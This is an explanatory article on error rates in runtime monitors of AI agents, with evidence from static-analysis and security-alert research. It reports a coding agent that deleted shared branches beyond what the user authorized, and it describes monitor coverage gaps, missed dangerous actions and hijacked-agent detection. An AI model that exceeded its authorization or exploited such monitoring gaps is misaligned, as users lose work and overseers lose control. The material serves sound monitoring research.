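# Precision and recall in runtime monitors of AI agents

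## Monitors, alerts and the arithmetic of error rates

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling web services. A runtime monitor is a program, often a second AI model, that checks those actions while the agent works or soon afterwards. When an action looks dangerous, the monitor either stops it or alerts a person.

Monitors let some dangerous actions through and flag some harmless ones. Making a monitor stricter reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. A few ratios measure how good a given balance is. They are simple to compute but easy to mix up, and when dangerous actions are rare, they give results that most people do not expect.

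### Actions, and two kinds of monitor

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act. An action here is a single use of a tool.

A developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test and then to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent takes four actions to repair the test: it opens the test file, searches the project for the function under test, edits two lines and reruns the tests. It then lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern that matches the old ones, and issues a command to delete them. The developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The repair is invented here, but the deletion comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts it from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior. Anthropic calls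 this behavior "overeager", meaning that the agent is trying to help with the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorized.

Real sessions are longer. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected 28 million tool calls by agents working on public GitHub projects and found an average of 45.6 per session. About 40% were file operations and 37% were shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do nearly anything on a computer. *TraceDance* (2026) reports averages of 52.4 calls per session for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 22.2 for another agent, OpenClaw.

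Many of an agent's actions can do little harm, so a monitor need not check them all. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's automatic mode generally lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project folder without review, and sends most other actions to the monitor. A monitor's coverage is the share of the agent's actions that it checks. Error rates that a developer computes only from checked actions don't reflect gaps in coverage. If a monitor catches 83% of the dangerous actions it checks, but checks only 90% of all dangerous actions, it catches about 75% overall.

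A blocking monitor stops an action before it runs, without asking a person. In the session above, it would block the delete command, and the agent would have to find another way or ask the developer. A reporting monitor sends alerts to a person, who has to triage them by checking whether each one is real and deciding what to do about it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, study a reporting set-up in which a detector scores the record of each finished session and an alert sends the session to an analyst. They point out that such a detector identifies hijacked sessions afterwards and does not prevent actions. In the recorded sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analyzes, 70% of Claude's tool calls took less than a second, so even with faster alerts, the branches would usually be gone before anyone had read the message.

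### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Each of the monitor's judgments has one of four outcomes. Flagging a dangerous action is a true positive, and letting one pass is a false negative, or miss. Flagging a harmless action is a false positive, or false alarm, and letting one pass is a true negative. Whether an action counts as dangerous may depend on more than the command itself. For example, deleting the shared branches would have been harmless if the developer had asked for exactly that.

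Four counts yield the rates that people quote:

- Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags: true positives divided by all dangerous actions.
- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, which is 1 minus recall.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags: false positives divided by all harmless actions.
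- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: true positives divided by all alerts.

Recall and the miss rate are calculated only from dangerous actions, and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones. Precision is calculated from both, so unlike the other rates, it depends on the relative sizes of the two groups.

### A day of 100,000 actions

Suppose that a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and that 10 of them are dangerous. The company's monitor has a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The example is invented, though the two rates are close to those that Anthropic has published for a blocking monitor. On an average day the monitor produces these counts:

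| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 8.3 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 400 | 99,590 | 99,990 |
| All actions | 408 | 99,592 | 100,000 |

About 8.3 of the 408 alerts are real, so precision is 2%, and a reviewer would find one real danger in every 49 alerts.

Nothing is wrong with the monitor. A dangerous action is about 207 times as likely as a harmless one to set it off (83% against 0.4%). But harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 9,999 to 1, and 9,999 divided by 207 leaves some 48 false alerts for every true one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, meaning the share of all judged actions that are dangerous, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

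precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Holding the monitor fixed and changing only the base rate gives:

| Base rate | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,300 | 360 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3 | 400 | 2% |
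| 1 in 100,000 | 0.83 | 400 | 0.2% |

Better recall would barely improve precision. A monitor that caught all 10 dangerous actions at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of 2.4%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 12,000, which is about 48 times lower than the current rate. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because the monitor classifies 99.6% of actions correctly, while one that never flagged anything would reach 99.99%.

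In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring the base rate when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson first illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

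Axelsson imagines a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean that only about 67% of alarms were correct. With a recall of 70%, the figure drops to 58%. At a seemingly strict false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are correct at best. Axelsson concludes that a detector is limited in practice more by its ability to avoid false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions. Axelsson acknowledges that the inputs were guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. In the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared published test results with the 1-in-100,000 requirement and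 found that several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

Base rates for agents are no more certain. In the Anthropic study, a Claude model classified about a million tool calls and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, which gives a rough hint of the base rate. That category includes sending an email to a customer, which is usually what the user wanted, so the truly dangerous share could be far smaller. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee unethical actions before another model takes them, reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. That figure is the rate of malicious requests from users, which the paper uses as the closest available proxy for misbehavior by models. At 8%, the hypothetical monitor would have a precision of 95% instead of 2%, so a precision figure is of little use without its base rate.

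### Thresholds and the curve of operating points

Many monitors score how suspicious each action looks and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more actions that should be flagged and more that shouldn't, so recall and the false-positive rate rise together. A monitor's operating point is its pair of error rates at a given threshold. A monitor that outputs only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but its developer can still move the operating point by changing the instructions. Anthropic's monitor runs in two stages, whose prompts differ only in the last instruction. In the first stage, that instruction is to err on the side of blocking, and in the second it is to reason carefully.

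A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the operating points at once. To draw one, an evaluator ranks a set of actions with known labels by score and lowers the threshold past one action at a time. Suppose there are four dangerous actions (D) and six harmless ones (H), ranked from most to least suspicious as D D H D H H D H H H. The curve starts at the bottom left of a square, where the monitor flags nothing. Each D the threshold passes raises recall, and so the curve, by a quarter, and each H moves the curve right by a sixth. It ends at the top right, where the monitor flags everything. A monitor that guessed at random would trace the diagonal, and any useful monitor's curve lies above it.

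The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the ten-action example, a dangerous action outranks a harmless one in 20 of the 24 possible pairs, so the area is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Neither axis of the ROC curve involves the base rate, so the curve looks the same whether half of all actions are dangerous or one in 10,000. When dangerous actions are rare, only the far left of the curve, where the false positive rate is very low, is useful. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still have low precision. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, a simple statistical model based on which tools an agent calls and how it behaves, had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold fixed in advance, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of the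 others. If 2% of sessions are attacked, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. On the same sessions, its precision was 7.3%.

The usual tests of detectors hide the problem because attacks are so common in them. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Their results also show that a monitor's false-positive rate depends on the sessions it sees, whereas the formula above treats it as fixed. The same statistical model flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was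 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard. A company whose agents do a lot of unusual but legitimate work is therefore likely to get more false alarms than a test on routine traffic would predict.

### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Researchers who work on agent monitors use "false positive rate" as defined above, for the share of harmless actions that a monitor flags. In writing about static analyzers, which are programs that search source code for defects without running it, the same term or a percentage of "false positives" usually means the share of reports that are wrong. *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022), for example, puts the false positives of any significant tool at very roughly 20%, meaning 20% of its reports. *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools* (2021) found precision between 18% and 57%, and describes the best result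 as almost half of the warnings being false positives. The unambiguous name for this quantity, which equals 1 minus precision, is the share of false alerts.

Counting this way is practical in static analysis because an analyzer gives its user a list of reports, and each one can be marked right or wrong. The other measure requires the number of places where the analyzer was correct to report nothing, and nobody can say how many non-defects a million lines of code contain. This problem doesn't arise with an agent's actions, which are easy to count.

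On the hypothetical day of 100,000 actions, the monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.4%, yet 98% of its alerts are false. Confusing the two measures is just as misleading in the opposite direction. A 20% share of false alerts sounds fifty times worse than a 0.4% false-positive rate. But to achieve that share at the same recall and base rate, the monitor could raise only two false alerts a day instead of 400, which is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 48,000.

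Even careful authors use "false alarm rate" for two different quantities. Axelsson defines it as the probability of an alarm given harmless behavior, but later writes of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms when discussing what a security officer will tolerate. That figure can only be the share of alarms that are false.

An effective false positive is any report on which the user takes no useful action, whether or not it is technically correct. Developers who misread a correct warning as false respond as if it were false, according to Google's book on software engineering, available on the company's Abseil site. *Deploying Static Analysis* reports that correct reports nobody cares about, such as a defect in neglected code, usually outnumber the false ones. A tool's share of effective false positives can therefore be well above its share of false alerts, so a figure from a survey of users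 may not be comparable with one from a laboratory test.

### Errors per action and errors per session

A false-positive rate of 0.4% per action means one mistake in 250 harmless actions. The person at the keyboard, however, notices whether the session went smoothly. If each judgment errs independently of the others, the chance of at least one false block in a session with *n* judged actions, all harmless, is

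1 − (1 − 0.004)^*n*.

For 25 judged actions this comes to about 10%, and for 100 to about 33%. Sessions with about 25 judged actions are ordinary. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, reports that more than 45% of agents' tool calls are shell commands, which a monitor usually has to judge. An average Claude Code session in *TraceDance* has 52 calls, so at that share about 24 of them would be shell commands.

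The assumption that false blocks are independent is convenient but probably false. A monitor that misclassifies a command is likely to do so again when the agent retries with a small variation, and a project with unusual infrastructure may trigger false blocks all day. When false blocks cluster this way, the average number per session stays the same (0.1 for 25 actions), but fewer sessions have any, and the affected sessions have several each.

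Published figures also mix per-action and per-chat rates. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the monitor in the coding tool Cursor blocks around 4% of the actions it judges, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. If blocks were independent and each one interrupted the user, two judged actions per chat would be enough to produce the 7%. But comparing the two rates gives little evidence about whether blocks cluster in certain chats, because the monitor judges only a small share of actions and a block usually goes back to the agent as an explanation without interrupting the user. The 4% also includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-positive rate in either sense.

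Changing the unit of analysis from actions to sessions changes the false-positive rate far more than the precision. Suppose the 100,000 actions are divided into 4,000 sessions of 25, the 10 dangerous actions fall in 10 different sessions, and a single flagged action flags the whole session, as in AlignmentCheck's released decision rule. If false alarms on different actions are independent, the monitor flags about 380 of the 3,990 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of 9.5%, up from 0.4% for actions. Precision is still about 2%, because the dangerous share also rises, from 1 in 10,000 actions to 1 in 400 sessions. Axelsson lists this "unit of analysis problem" among the open questions of intrusion detection. In the imagined installation, the same false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces ten false alarms a day if the detector judges single log records and one if it judges them in groups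 of ten.

The miss rate also depends on whether misses are counted per action or per session. With a recall of 83% per action and independent errors, a monitor would flag at least one dangerous action in 99.5% of sessions that contain three. Independence is even harder to defend here. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session, such as the user's request to "clean up the PR", as consent to the action, and the same mistake can carry over to the next action. One flag is enough for a reporting monitor, because it puts the whole session in front of an analyst, but a blocking monitor that catches only the third action has already let the first two run.

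## Why developers ignore or abandon static analyzers

Monitors for AI agents are only a few years old, so nobody knows how people will treat their alerts after a decade of false alarms. Programmers have used static analyzers, which search code for defects without running it, for far longer. Many defects break a rule that is easy to state. For example, a function that locks shared data has to unlock it on every path through the code, so the analyzer follows the paths and reports any that lack the unlocking step. A programmer then decides which reports are real and fixes some of them, which is much the same job that a reporting monitor gives its user.

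False positives are the most common complaint. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviews 89 papers about analyzers that look for security flaws. More than two-thirds mention false positives as a problem for developers, nearly twice as many as mention the next most common complaint, poorly presented output. These counts measure how often researchers raise a problem, so they can't show how much it contributes to developers ignoring or abandoning analyzers.

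### Correct warnings that count as false

Google's engineers judge static analyzers by their effective false positives, the reports on which users take no positive action, because they let the user decide whether a report was worth making. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) notes that even a mistaken report doesn't count as an effective false positive if it prompts a developer to make the code more readable.

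A check that Google engineers added in 2014 illustrates the definition. It examined calls to a function that builds text messages from a template and a list of values. The function recognizes only `%s` as a placeholder, but it resembles the much older printf, which accepts many kinds, such as `%d` for a whole number. When a programmer wrote one `%d` and supplied one number, the check therefore reported an extra value. About once a week, someone complained that the check was wrong because the placeholders and values matched in number. The check was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the check's message to state that the function accepts only `%s`.

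The team changed only the check's wording, so its accuracy stayed the same while its effective false positives fell. This is clearer evidence of cause than most evidence on analyzers, though it concerns a single check and about one complaint a week.

Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, also saw developers dismiss reports of real errors when they turned a research analyzer into a commercial product, Coverity. One programmer defended using a block of memory after releasing it, on the grounds that the program had not requested any memory in between. Another insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element past the end of an array. Customers commonly labeled any report they did not understand as false, so the team dropped some analyses whose reports were hard to explain. For many years Coverity did not report concurrency errors, which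 are mistakes in how parts of a program that run at the same time share data, because they were too hard to explain to many users, even though they were not too difficult to find.

Relying on users' reactions is risky because users can misjudge what matters. Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, classified 256 serious incidents in 17 of Microsoft's online services and attributed 65% of them to reliability errors. When they asked Microsoft developers which kinds of issue an analyzer should detect, reliability ranked ninth out of thirteen. A company that cared only about effective false positives might switch off the checks that could prevent most of its outages.

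### How many false reports people put up with

Bessey and colleagues write about Coverity, which by the end of 2009 had about 700 customers with more than a billion lines of code among them. In their experience, once more than 30% of reports are false, users easily begin to ignore the tool, and real bugs get lost among the false ones. Because users now trust the tool less, they dismiss complicated but correct reports as false, which lowers their trust further. True reports sometimes started this cycle too, when users did not understand them. Coverity aimed to keep false reports below 20% in its established checks.

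They also doubt that one percentage captures the problem, because the first few reports affect people's opinion of the tool far more than later ones. If the first three or so are false, people tend to dismiss the tool. In a Coverity sales trial, an engineer typically ran the analyzer on the customer's code in the morning and presented the results that afternoon, with no time to pick out the good ones. If one report in five is false and the errors are independent, the first three are all false in fewer than 1 trial in 100. If half the reports are false, this happens in 1 trial in 8. It is probably more common in practice, because false reports tend to cluster when the analyzer makes a wrong assumption about a customer's code. A foolish mistake is especially damaging because it embarrasses whoever argued for buying the tool.

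The 30% figure is a vendor's judgment. Bessey and colleagues publish no data to support it, and they warn that drawing lessons from a single company has obvious problems.

Christakis and Bird asked developers directly. They invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 (19%) answered. One question was what share of false reports they would tolerate at most:

| Share of reports that are false | Developers who would accept it |
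|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 24% |

Based on these answers, an analyzer that only just met Coverity's target would satisfy about a quarter of developers. But developers may tolerate more false warnings than they say. In the 2021 comparison described earlier, 43% of the warnings from the most precise of the six analyzers were wrong. Very few of the survey's respondents would accept that rate, yet developers use such tools anyway, and 53% of respondents ran an analyzer at least once a week.

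The respondents ranked false positives third among their complaints about analyzers, behind irrelevant checks that are switched on by default and bad warning messages. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, all of whom thought analyzers were worth using. Nineteen criticized how hard the results were to understand, 17 the difficulty of customizing the tools, 15 the way the tools fitted into their work, 14 the output, and 9 the support for teamwork. The "output" group includes complaints about the number of warnings and their layout, so the study has no separate count for false reports. Some participants said that false reports would bother them less if the tools presented the results better. All the participants had used an analyzer, so the study can't explain why other developers never try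 one.

Some developers tolerate many false positives. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) recalls that when he was a graduate student working on analyzers, the conventional wisdom was that nobody would use a tool with many false reports. By 2017 he had noticed developers on various projects working through large numbers of mostly false reports in case a few were real. He quotes a user of an extremely expensive tool that missed obvious bugs and flagged harmless code, both seemingly at random. The user thought the tool was worth the price if it caught bugs that human developers missed. This is a blog post about a few communities, but it suggests that developers' tolerance for false positives depends on how much they value finding a real bug.

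### Google's attempts with FindBugs

Google tried three times to get its engineers to use FindBugs, a free analyzer for Java. In 2006 a small team began running it every night over the whole codebase and listed the findings on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but engineers rarely opened the dashboard because it was outside their usual workflow and they had trouble telling new issues from old ones.

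The team then checked each night's new findings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. During a company-wide week of work on FindBugs warnings in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640. If only a fix counts as positive action, 84% of the reviewed warnings were effective false positives, even though engineers had thought 44% worth a bug report. Many of the unfixed warnings described real bugs that were not important enough to fix. Sadowski and colleagues concluded that checking findings by hand and filing reports could not continue on a large scale.

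In its third attempt, the team posted the findings as comments in code review, where colleagues check a proposed change before it enters the codebase. Developers could hide false reports and filter the rest by the confidence level FindBugs assigned them. Google dropped this setup in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Developers had lost trust in FindBugs because of its effective false positives, and their personal filters showed colleagues different findings for the same code.

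Its successor, Tricorder, also shows findings in code review, but with "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons beside each. Clicking "Not useful" files a bug report with the team that owns the analyzer. If more than 10% of the clicks for an analyzer are "Not useful", the Tricorder team disables it until its owners improve it. (Google is stricter with checks that stop a program from compiling.) In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, or less than 5% of the total. This figure excludes findings that people ignored without clicking either button, although Google counts those as effective false positives too.

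Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that the first author initially chose the 10% cutoff somewhat arbitrarily. They add that it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff for similar systems elsewhere. The cutoff alone can't explain Tricorder's success, because much else changed too. Many findings come with a fix that the developer who wrote the code can apply from the review tool. Settings apply to a whole project, not to one person, so everyone working on it sees the same findings. Engineers outside the Tricorder team had written 125 of its 146 analyzers, often after tracking down the relevant bug in their own code.

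### The same analysis at a different moment

According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), Facebook engineers first ran the analyzer Infer once a night on the company's entire Android codebase. They reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The developers fixed almost none of these issues, even though the engineers had worked to reduce the share of false reports to what they thought was less than 20%.

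The team then ran Infer on each proposed change and had it post comments in code review. Developers now fixed over 70% of the reported issues. The analysis had not changed and, according to the team, neither had the share of false reports.

Facebook's developers were not surprised and gave two explanations. First, to act on a report about old code, a programmer has to put aside the current problem and recall another, whereas the author of a change under review is already thinking about that code. Second, a report about old code may reach someone who has never worked on it, while a comment on a change goes to the person who probably caused the problem.

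In code review, Infer by default reports only the issues that a change introduces. The nightly runs covered code that had already survived testing and use, so the bugs left in it may have mattered less. Google found evidence of this "survivor effect" when it surveyed developers who had just hit a compiler error and others who had received a proposed fix for the same problem in existing code. The first group considered 74% of the issues real problems, and the second only 21%. Some of Infer's improvement may therefore come from reporting bugs that were more worth fixing. Code review also adds pressure that a nightly list lacks, because a colleague can ask why the author has not dealt with a comment.

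The initial sample was small, but a rise in the fix rate from near zero to over 70% is too large to be luck. With about four in five reports correct, developers ignored nearly all of them in one setting and fixed most of them in the other. The designer of an agent monitor faces a similar choice between alerting the developer running the session and an analyst who sees the record the next day. Both of the developers' explanations would be reasons to alert the developer, though Facebook's programmers were fixing their own code, which is easier than judging what an agent did.

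### Who stops, and what they think of misses

In the Microsoft survey, only 9% of respondents, about 34 people, said they had used analyzers and stopped. That share would probably be larger if false reports drove people away from analyzers altogether. Of those who stopped, 24% did so because their team no longer required an analyzer and 18% because they had moved to a team or company that did not use one. Another 21% could not find an analyzer that fitted their needs, about half of them because of their programming language. The group is very small, but these results suggest that managers often decide whether an analyzer stays in use.

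Christakis and Bird nevertheless conclude that high false positive rates lead to disuse. The two findings are compatible if "disuse" includes ignoring a tool that is still running. One respondent wrote that many people ignored their team's analyzer because it could have a lot of false positives. A company that requires an analyzer may therefore run it every night while hardly anyone reads its output, and a count of people who stopped using the analyzer would not show this.

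The survey's results on missed bugs seem to conflict as well. Of fifteen complaints about analyzers, "misses too many issues" ranked second to last, far below false positives. But when Christakis and Bird made the developers choose, 49.3% preferred an analyzer that gave fewer false reports even if it missed some real issues, and 50.7% preferred one that found more real issues even if it also gave more false reports.

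The likely reason is that people seldom notice a miss until the bug comes to light some other way, whereas a false report annoys whoever reads it. Bessey and colleagues list the exceptions. Some potential customers planted bugs to see whether Coverity would find them, and many checked whether it found important past bugs. Users also objected when an upgrade stopped reporting errors that the previous version had found. A ranking of complaints therefore understates how much people care about misses.

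Better recall can be unwelcome. At one company, Coverity's analyzer found about 2,400 errors, and over time the programmers fixed about 1,200. A new version then found 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work and the old version had missed so many errors.

The acceptable number of false reports also depends on how much harm a missed problem could do. Facebook accepts more false reports for issues that could affect security or privacy than for ordinary crashes, and more for crashes than for style advice. Security engineers see all the alarms that Zoncolan, its security analyzer, raises on more than 100 million lines of existing code. Only about a third of Zoncolan's categories, those that have passed extensive testing, run on proposed changes. Facebook thus tolerates more false security reports partly by sending the less certain alarms to specialists.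 Even so, users acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's reports. Developers acted on only about 50% of the data race reports from Infer, but said they valued them because these concurrency errors are hard to debug.

Facebook makes no claims about its analyzers' true positive or false negative rates, because its code changes too fast for people to judge every report and nobody can count the bugs that remain unknown. It tracks the action rate and observed missed bugs instead. The action rate is the share of reports that lead someone to act, for example by changing the code or opening a task for the team responsible. A high rate does not prove that the actions were worthwhile. An observed missed bug is one that the analyzer failed to report but that was found another way, such as by a security review or an outside researcher. Zoncolan, one of the analyzers, had about 11 of these in more than two years.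 That number is a minimum, since it omits bugs that nobody has found.

### How false reports pile up

As developers work through a list of warnings, the share that are false positives grows. In *False Positives Over Time*, a one-page paper from Coverity, Andy Chou (2005) points out that developers fix the real defects but tend to leave the code behind the false reports unchanged, so the analyzer reports the same false positives on every run.

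Suppose an analyzer's first run on a project produces 100 reports, 80 of them correct, and each week's new code adds 10 more in the same proportion. Developers fix every real defect before the next run, but the false reports stay on the list. After ten weeks, the list contains 8 real reports from the latest week and 40 false ones, half of them from the first run. The share of false reports has risen from 20% to 83%, although the analyzer is as precise on new code as it was on the first day. The assumption that developers fix everything is extreme, but the example shows how a tool with respectable precision can give its users a list of mostly false reports.

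Chou goes through six remedies, each with a drawback:

- Developers can mark false reports with comments in the code, but some refuse to add them.
- They can correct the assumption that led the analyzer astray, which removes a whole class of false reports at once. This is hard to understand and may hide other bugs.
- They can rewrite the code until the analyzer stops objecting, which most are unwilling to do.
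- They can turn off the offending checks, and lose whatever real bugs those would have found.
- The analyzer can put the likeliest bugs first, but users have trouble deciding where to stop reading, because they fear missing a bug as much as they hate false reports.
- The analyzer can remember which reports users have marked as false. It then has to recognize the same report after the code around it has changed, and users very much dislike it when a false report comes back.

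Showing only new issues, as Infer does in code review, avoids most of the problem. Many of Coverity's customers came up with a similar rule themselves. If the first run found more than about 1,000 bugs, they recorded those bugs and fixed only the ones that appeared later. This keeps the list short but leaves old defects in place, including serious ones.

In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 7,357 suppressions in 46 open-source Python projects. Suppressions are comments that tell an analyzer to ignore a certain kind of warning at a certain place. In ten projects that the researchers studied in detail, the number of suppressions tended to grow over time, and 50.8% of them no longer hid any warning. Of 1,537 suppressions whose history the researchers traced, 59 may have hidden at least 184 warnings that arose only later, which the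 developers probably didn't intend. Exceptions in an agent monitor could cause a similar problem. An exception that silences a daily false alert about a cleanup command may also silence the alert when an agent uses the same command to delete something important.

Developers suppress correct warnings as well as false ones. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) examined samples of suppressions from Java projects, 368 from configuration files and 340 from code comments. Only 5% of the first sample and 4% of the second concerned warnings that were strictly false. In 68% and 61%, the warning fitted its description but called for no change, often because the analyzer had made an assumption that did not hold for that code. In the remaining 27% and 34%, the warning was right and the developers had put off the work. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, name false positives among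 the common reasons for suppression. The disagreement may be largely about definitions, since a warning based on a wrong assumption could count as false in one study and as unactionable in the other. Liargkovas and colleagues also inferred the reasons from the code, without asking the developers.

Most warnings stay in the code. Amit (2026), in *Which Alert Removals are Beneficial?*, ran an analyzer on the February and August 2022 versions of Python files that developers had changed between those months. Only 5% of the 109,895 alerts in the February versions had disappeared by August. Kószó, Aladics and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports*, collected more than a million warnings from 102 Java projects. They labeled a warning actionable if it disappeared when someone changed the code around it, and non-actionable if it persisted.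 For one of their two analyzers, 82% of the rules produced warnings of both kinds, so turning off a whole rule usually discards some warnings that developers would act on. In both studies the researchers ran the analyzers themselves, so developers may have read and rejected the warnings that persisted, or never seen them.

Some of the ignored alerts deserved attention. Amit manually fixed 521 alerts in randomly chosen files and offered the fixes to the projects' owners, who accepted 271. Fixing alerts about overlong functions made the code much simpler. Amit estimates that simplifying such code might reduce a file's tendency to bugs by 5.5 percentage points, and that a third of Python files could benefit. That estimate is based on similar changes that developers had made on their own, not on the randomized part of the study, so it may partly reflect careful developers who both simplify their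 code and make fewer mistakes.

### What drives people away

None of these studies varied the share of false reports while keeping everything else the same. In the cases with a clear before and after, Google reworded a message and Facebook moved its reports to code review, while precision stayed the same. These cases show that wording and delivery can determine whether people act on a correct report, but they can't show how much precision matters.

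The best evidence that good timing is not enough comes from comparing Facebook's Infer with Google's third attempt to use FindBugs. Both tools posted their findings in code review, yet Google's developers lost confidence in FindBugs. Effective false positives may have contributed, but developers also saw different findings from their colleagues, and FindBugs sometimes presented old issues as new. The two companies also differed in their tools, code and habits, so the comparison suggests that precision mattered but cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences.

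Distrust also raises the share of reports recorded as false, which companies use to explain the distrust. If 20% of an analyzer's reports are false and wary developers also dismiss a quarter of the correct ones, they will record 40% of the reports as false. Anyone who compared tools using such records would find the most "false positives" among the least trusted tools, even if distrust caused part of the difference.

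The well-known limits on the share of false reports measure different things, so they don't independently confirm one another. Google's 10% is based on clicks on two buttons, Microsoft's 15 to 20% on answers about a hypothetical tool, and Coverity's 30% on a vendor's experience with its customers. Christakis and Bird also cite Coverity's target in support of their own limit for Microsoft. The three sources agree that people lose patience well before most reports are false. This is plausible for agent monitors too, but the rate at which someone watching an agent would lose patience can't be determined from these sources. A company could measure it by giving comparable groups of users the same true alerts, delivered in the same way, with different numbers of false ones mixed in.

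## What it costs to check an alert

Every alert from a reporting monitor takes someone time to check, whether or not it is correct. The time per alert limits how many alerts a team can read, and a dangerous action in an unread alert is effectively missed.

### The work behind one alert

Suppose the monitor reports the agent that deleted old branches from the shared server. An analyst reads the command and the steps around it, then works out what the developer asked for. The request to "clean up old branches" may be dozens of steps back, and because it is ambiguous, the analyst may have to ask the developer what it meant. The analyst then decides whether the deletion was authorized and records the result. If it wasn't, someone also has to restore the branches.

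Security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that watch an organization's computers for attacks, have done similar work for decades. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a university SOC where analysts review an alert, gather evidence from logs and other tools, decide whether the activity is harmless, and document the result. They also rely on their knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts.

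Without that knowledge, checking is slow. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21. One practitioner described a flood of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks didn't know about it either.

The paper's title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false but the team still had to look at them. Most of these were what another analyst called "benign triggers", alarms that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. One retailer set off an alarm for database attacks whenever it sold a "drop table", because the product shares its name with a command that deletes data. Many alerts about agents are likely to be benign triggers too, since the user may have wanted the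 flagged action.

Checking an alert also interrupts other work, and the effect of that is harder to measure. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes context switching as an added burden for companies that run security operations centers for many customers. With agents, the burden depends on who gets the alert. The developer running the session knows what they asked for and may decide in seconds, but has to break off other work. An analyst who reads alerts all day loses less time to the interruption but more to working out what the developer asked for.

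### Minutes per alert

Few researchers have timed this work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Those who worked without AI took about 57 minutes, or a little over two minutes per email. (The paper gives the unit as seconds, but 57 seconds is too short to judge 25 emails.) Most alerts probably take longer to check, because emails are short and the researchers had already collected the evidence in a folder.

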